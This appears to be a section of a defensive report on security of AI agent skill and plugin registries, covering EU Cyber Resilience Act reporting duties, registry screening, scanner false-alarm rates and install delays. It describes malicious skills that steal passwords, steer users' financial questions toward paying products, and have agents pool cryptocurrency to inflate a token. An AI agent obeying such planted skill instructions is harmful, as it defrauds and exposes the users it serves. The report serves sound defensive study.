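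A manufacturer must report a vulnerability when it learns of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. It must also report incidents that severely affect the security of its product. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines:

- **Within 24 hours** of learning of the problem, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
- **Within 72 hours**, it sends a fuller notification.
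- **A final report** on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month.

The duty also covers products that were already on sale. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains that manufacturers do not have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September.

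Who has to report depends mainly on whether the software is part of a business:

| Who | Duty to report |
|---|---|
| A company that supplies an agent commercially in the EU | Since 11 September 2026 |
| An open-source steward, an organisation that gives a project sustained support without being its manufacturer | From 11 December 2027, to the extent that it takes part in development |
| A person who shares a free skill outside any business | Generally none |
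| A registry that only hosts other people's skills | None for those skills |

The Commission published guidance on these categories in July 2026. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the law generally doesn't cover freely available open-source software unless somebody markets it as part of a commercial activity. Dana would therefore have no duty to report an attack on her free skill. A company that built the skill into an invoicing product and sold that product in the EU would have to report attacks on it.

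The OpenClaw Foundation may count as a steward. The law's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), lists as examples of sustained support governing an open-source product, steering its development and hosting its code.

According to Prighter's *Recital 20*, part of the law's preamble, hosting software on an open repository or package manager does not by itself count as putting it on the market. The operator becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. Even then, the reporting duty applies to manufacturers and stewards, not distributors. A marketplace that charged for skills might have other obligations under the law, but it would have to report attacks only on its own products.

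The duty covers few of the flaws that scanners find in skills. Nobody would have to report the flaw in Dana's outdated PDF package, however old the advisory, unless somebody had exploited the flaw in a commercial product. The reports go to a national incident response team and ENISA, not to users. ENISA adds vulnerabilities to a public European database once they have been fixed.

The reporting platform opened on 11 September, but ENISA's page, updated on 15 October, does not list the number of reports received. Voluntary reporting, open to anyone, is planned for a later phase. ENISA's first trend report is due within 24 months of the start date, so official figures may not appear until September 2028.

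## Screening and removal by registries

Private reports and advisories work only if a maintainer wants to fix the problem. The publisher of a malicious skill does not, so users depend on the registry to reject the skill, remove it after publication or ban the publisher's account.

### How ClawHub screens releases

ClawHub requires publishers to have a GitHub account of a minimum age, which a user guide on ClawHub puts at 14 days. This slows an attacker who needs to replace a banned account, but not one who already has other old accounts or has stolen someone else's.

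In February 2026, after the first reports of ClawHavoc, OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus programs. The scan ran after publication, so people could install a skill before the result arrived. ClawHub blocked downloads of skills rated malicious and kept those rated suspicious available with a warning. It also rescanned all active skills daily.

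ClawHub now holds back each release until the checks finish. According to OpenClaw, users cannot find, install or download a pending release. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub does not publish the release.

ClawHub's verdict on a skill draws on two outside scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, weighs their findings and compares what the skill claims to do with what it asks for. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub also rejects skills containing one type of file that A.I.G cannot yet inspect.

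Users see the result as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, next to a separate risk level for how much the skill could do. A legitimate skill that posts to a company's social media accounts might get Review and medium risk, because it needs the authority to post on the company's behalf.

After publication, any signed-in user can report a listing. OpenClaw can then hide it, block downloads, cancel the publisher's access tokens or ban the account. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. If a publisher gets an automatic warning and still exceeds the limit after the deadline, ClawHub may automatically act against the account, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*.

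According to the same page, users should not report vulnerabilities in a skill's code this way, because ClawHub does not maintain other people's skills. Someone who found the unchecked file name in Dana's skill would have to report it to Dana.

### What the other registries check

| Registry | Before a release is available | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Automated checks on every release | User reports, staff review, hidden listings and bans |
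| skills.sh | Nothing comparable, because the skills are already on GitHub | Results from several outside scanners, and removal after reports |
| Official MCP registry | A check that the package and its listing belong together | Malware scanning left mainly to npm, PyPI and Docker Hub |
| Anthropic's plugin directory | A security scan of every version, and usually a human decision to publish | A new scan for each update, and delisting |
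| npm and PyPI | Mainly rules about accounts, names and tokens | Removal of malware, often after a security firm reports it |

Anthropic's directory has the strictest process of the five. It follows one branch or label in the plugin's GitHub repository and scans each new commit there. By default, an Anthropic reviewer publishes each version that passes, although some plugins can release later versions automatically. While a version is waiting, or if it fails, users keep getting the last published one. If an update fails the security scan, all later versions wait until a reviewer has cleared the plugin. Developers can appeal.

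This handles changes made after review better than a single approval does. It still depends on the scan, which covers the plugin's own folder but not what a web page or remote server might send the agent later.

npm and PyPI publish new releases almost immediately. PyPI's administrators can quarantine a reported project, which stops new installations while they investigate, and they can release it again if the report was wrong. Quarantine after a report is easier to justify than quarantine after an automated alert, because somebody has usually looked at the code before reporting it.

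### Which Claude users get a malware scan

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic checks Claude add-ons for malware only for companies on its Enterprise plan. That restriction applies to add-ons that a company's staff upload themselves, but not to the plugins in Anthropic's public directory.

| How the add-on arrives | Scan for malicious content |
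|---|---|
| From Anthropic's public plugin directory | Yes, for every version |
| Uploaded by a member of an Enterprise organisation | Yes, if the setting is on |
| Uploaded on any other plan | No |
| Uploaded through Anthropic's programming interface | No |
| Already in the organisation when scanning began | No, unless somebody edits it |
| An MCP server that the organisation connects | No |

Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* says the Enterprise scan has been on by default for organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026, except those with certain data protection arrangements, such as organisations that handle health data under US rules. A scan ends in a pass, a warning or a block, and an owner or authorised administrator can override a block for one version.

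Novaknown's criticism of the gap between plans is fair. A ten-person company that shares skills internally gets no scan, and Enterprise plans start at 20 seats. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* advises anyone without the scan to read every file, run the scripts in a sandbox and have someone other than the author do the review, but few ten-person companies have a colleague who can do that.

### Copies that users have already installed

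Taking down a listing stops new installations but leaves existing copies in place. ClawHub emails a publisher when a scan rates a version malicious, but its moderation rules don't mention notifying people who installed it. OpenClaw's *Security* promises public disclosure if malicious content reaches users because of a failure in the platform itself, though somebody who installed a skill months ago might never see that notice.

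When a developer delists a plugin from Anthropic's directory, installed copies stop getting updates and Anthropic may remove them. Microsoft's marketplace for its VS Code editor uninstalls an extension from users' machines once Microsoft blocks it, according to Novaknown. The OSV database lists malicious npm and PyPI packages, so anyone who runs a scanner on a lock file can find installed ones.

ClawHub could do something similar through its installer. Automatic removal would let the registry delete software from people's computers, and a false alarm could break a working agent. A warning at the next update check would avoid this. Either way, users need to know what happened, because deleting a skill does not secure any passwords it has already stolen.

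### Why marketplaces flag 6% or 46.8% of skills

In March 2026, ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, skills.sh flagged 23%, and SkillsDirectory, another skill catalogue, flagged 6%. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected these figures in *Context Matters* and suspected that most of the alerts were false. To screen skills, ClawHub combined VirusTotal with a language model, skills.sh showed the results of several outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory applied more than 50 fixed rules.

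*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published ClawHub's verdicts on the 67,453 skills listed in the registry on 31 May. The paper sometimes describes the flagged skills as malicious, but ClawScan rated only 206 skills (0.31%) malicious and 25,504 (37.8%) suspicious.

The three scanners that ClawHub used in May seldom flagged the same skills. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had an alert from only one scanner and 468 had alerts from all three. The scanners look for different things. SkillSpector reported a problem in 75.3% of the skills rated suspicious but in only 14 of the 206 rated malicious. VirusTotal, which recognises known malware in files, had flagged 150 of the 206.

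Those 150 are weaker support for VirusTotal than they seem, because ClawScan considered VirusTotal's result in reaching its verdict. A language model produced nearly all of the verdicts, and no person checked them for the published data. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and they argue for using several scanners together. Their data support this, but the current *Security Audits* page does not list VirusTotal among ClawHub's inputs. It is not yet known whether the newer combination finds the same malware.

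Holzbauer and colleagues tried to reduce the false alarms by examining each flagged skill's repository. A skill that reads cloud access keys looks suspicious on its own, but makes sense in the repository of a tool that manages cloud servers. The researchers compared each skill with its repository's documentation and code, and considered the repository's age, activity and popularity. Of 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and a repository, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

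The method removes many false alarms, but it may also clear some real attacks. The attacker in the Paperclip campaign copied an entire genuine project, so the altered skills matched the project around them. Holzbauer and colleagues also found seven abandoned repositories, with 121 listed skills between them, that a stranger could have taken over, and a hijacked repository would look old and established. The researchers had no reliable collection of known malicious skills, so they could not measure how many attacks the method would miss. The method also does not work for a skill that exists only on ClawHub.

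### How a low base rate produces false alarms

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if very few skills are malicious. At the 0.31% malicious rate in ClawHub's May verdicts, a registry of 100,000 skills would have 310 malicious skills and 99,690 harmless ones.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, tested several detectors on a benchmark of labelled skills. Their own detector, a small language model trained for the task, caught 95.6% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless ones. In the imaginary registry, it would catch 296 of the 310 malicious skills and wrongly flag 3,290 of the 99,690 harmless ones, so 296 of its 3,586 alerts, or 8.3%, would be real.

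| Detector, with its measured rates | Malicious skills caught (of 310) | Harmless skills flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen (95.6% caught, 3.3% false alarms) | 296 | 3,290 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 without examples (72.1%, 0.7%) | 224 | 698 | 24% |
| SkillSpector at its default setting (10.5%, 0.7%) | 33 | 698 | 4.5% |
| SkillScreen on skills from unfamiliar sources (97.3%, 36.0%) | 302 | 35,888 | 0.8% |

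SkillScreen misses 14 malicious skills, compared with 86 for GPT-5.5, but it gives reviewers almost four times as much to read, and a smaller share of its alerts are real. SkillScreen's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%, roughly a tenth of the measured rate, for half of its alerts to be real.

The last row matters for any registry that buys a scanner. Huang and colleagues found that SkillScreen coped well with new kinds of attack but raised far more false alarms on harmless skills from collections it had not been trained on. SkillSpector had a low false-alarm rate in this test, but on ClawHub it reported findings in 32,856 of the 67,453 skills, according to IT Brief UK. ClawHub probably counts milder findings than SkillSpector's default setting does.

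The share of a scanner's alerts that are real depends on how common malicious skills are. In early February 2026, when Koi judged 12% of ClawHub malicious, about 80% of SkillScreen's alerts would have been real. At the 0.16% that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed on two other catalogues, about 4% would be. The same scanner could therefore be accurate enough for automatic blocking when malware is widespread, but raise too many false alarms for it a few months later.

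False alarms also take up staff time. OpenClaw said in June that ClawHub was scanning thousands of new releases a day. If 3,000 releases arrived each day and 0.31% were malicious, SkillScreen would raise about 9 real alerts and 99 false ones. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 18 hours. This helps explain why ClawHub blocks only the clearest cases and attaches warnings to the rest, leaving the user to decide.

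### What scanners found in practice

Results on real catalogues vary widely, and some are better than the example suggests. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. Its tool links the sensitive steps in a skill's instructions, code and settings, then looks for harmful combinations, such as reading a password file and sending its contents elsewhere. The tool flagged 620 skills, of which manual review confirmed 400 (65%) as malicious.

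In a laboratory test on 200 skills, the same tool had wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms across the seven registries, but it raised only 220, a rate of 0.15%. The harmless skills in the test were probably harder to tell from malicious ones than the average skill is, so a benchmark can overstate false alarms as well as understate them. Nobody reviewed the other 149,488 skills, so the number of attacks the tool missed is unknown. The registries had not yet confirmed the 400 when the paper appeared.

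Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces, including ClawHub and skills.sh. Human reviewers confirmed 131 of 359 flagged skills as malicious. The paper reports a precision of 83%, but these counts give 36%, or 59% if the 80 skills that the researchers classed as offensive security tools also count as correct detections. Of the malicious skills, 82 were disguised as something harmless, and SkillSpector and a scanner from Cisco missed most of those.

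A company that scans only skills it has already chosen has an even lower base rate than a registry. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports a SkillSpector scan of 107 skills, plugins and groups of settings at the company Workloft. Alfred and Bob checked all 276 serious alerts by hand. Of these, 269 (97.5%) were false, 7 accurately described risky settings or instructions, and none concerned malicious content. Some alerts flagged skills that quoted an attack to warn the agent about it.

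Alfred and Bob then planted ten malicious skills of their own. A rule that blocked anything with a serious alert stopped nine of them but would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. SkillSpector's default verdict, based on a total risk score, would have let four of the ten through. Workloft uses the strict rule and treats each block as a request for human review. That is manageable with 107 items but would not be for a registry the size of ClawHub.

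Between February and May 2026, while ClawHub was screening skills with VirusTotal and ClawScan, Unit 42, the research team at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three distributed malware. Another steered users' financial questions towards products that paid its publisher. The fifth had agents pool cryptocurrency to push up the price of a token that its operator had already bought. The last two contain little that an antivirus program would recognise, because the harm comes from the advice they give and the transactions they prompt.

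The five skills that Unit 42 found are a tiny share of the catalogue, but it may have missed others. The security firm JFrog had publicly described one of the five in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub could have removed that skill by acting on JFrog's report, without a better scanner. It deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. It has since added SkillSpector and A.I.G, but no comparable study has yet tested the new combination.

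### Two-factor login and short-lived tokens

Besides scanning what people publish, registries use account rules to limit who can publish. PyPI has required two-factor authentication for every account since January 2024, so a stolen password alone is no longer enough to sign in. An attacker can still get in by tricking a maintainer into approving the login or by controlling the maintainer's computer, where a session may already be open.

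Publishing tokens are a separate weakness because automated tools use them without a second factor. Removing long-lived tokens, for example by using trusted publishing, would have dealt with about half of the malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied, though the attackers might have targeted maintainers' accounts instead.

Giving tokens an expiry date helps less than removing them. Cline was hijacked eight days after a researcher described the weakness in its release process. A token that expired after a week would have been useless by then, unless Cline had replaced it and exposed the new one in the same way. A one-week expiry also does not stop malware that uses a stolen token within minutes.

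### What a waiting period would have stopped

Several installers, including pnpm, can refuse any release younger than a chosen age. This relies on someone else finding the malware during the wait. A one-day wait would have kept out 88% of the malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's study.

Those were all hijacked npm and PyPI releases, which security firms watch closely. Including other cases from 2025 and 2026 gives a less favourable picture:

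| Malicious software | Time until discovery or removal | One-day wait | Two-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios (npm) | Under 3 hours | Stops it | Stops it |
| Nx (npm) | 4 to 5 hours | Stops it | Stops it |
| Cline (npm) | About 8 hours | Stops it | Stops it |
| Two PyPI packages from the Paperclip attacker | Under 2 hours each | Stops both | Stops both |
| postmark-mcp (npm) | About a week | Misses it | Stops it |
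| Altered Paperclip skills (skills.sh) | 22 days | Misses them | Misses them |
| The skill that JFrog described (ClawHub) | At least six weeks after disclosure | Misses it | Misses it |

A one-day wait would have stopped five of these eight attacks, counting the two PyPI packages separately. A two-week wait would have stopped all six on npm and PyPI but neither of the two on skill registries. Eight well-known cases cannot give a reliable rate, and the list excludes malware that nobody has found. Even so, the Paperclip attacker's two PyPI packages and altered skills are useful to compare because the same attacker was behind both.

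A waiting period before installing new releases works only as well as the monitoring done during it. Automated scanners found the harmful axios releases and would have done so even if every user had been waiting. Users noticed the attack on Nx because the software behaved oddly on their machines, so if everyone had waited a day, nobody would have noticed the attack until the wait was over unless a scanner had caught it. Skill registries would need the same constant outside scanning that npm and PyPI have before a short wait could protect their users.

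Waiting before installing new releases also delays security fixes. For people who update only when an alert arrives, the wait often adds no delay. The three OpenClaw fixes described earlier were all at least 20 days old when their CVE records appeared, so a two-week wait would already have ended. People who would otherwise install every new release at once would run a version with a known flaw for 14 more days under a two-week wait. A one-day wait would delay their fixes by only one day and would still have stopped most of the hijacks.

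An installer could exempt security fixes from the wait, but it would need a safe way to recognise them. If it accepted the publisher's own label, an attacker with a stolen account could mark a harmful release as an urgent fix. It could instead require an advisory that names the fixed version and has been checked by a separate party, such as GitHub's reviewers. An attacker would then have to deceive the reviewers as well, but real fixes would still have to wait for the review.
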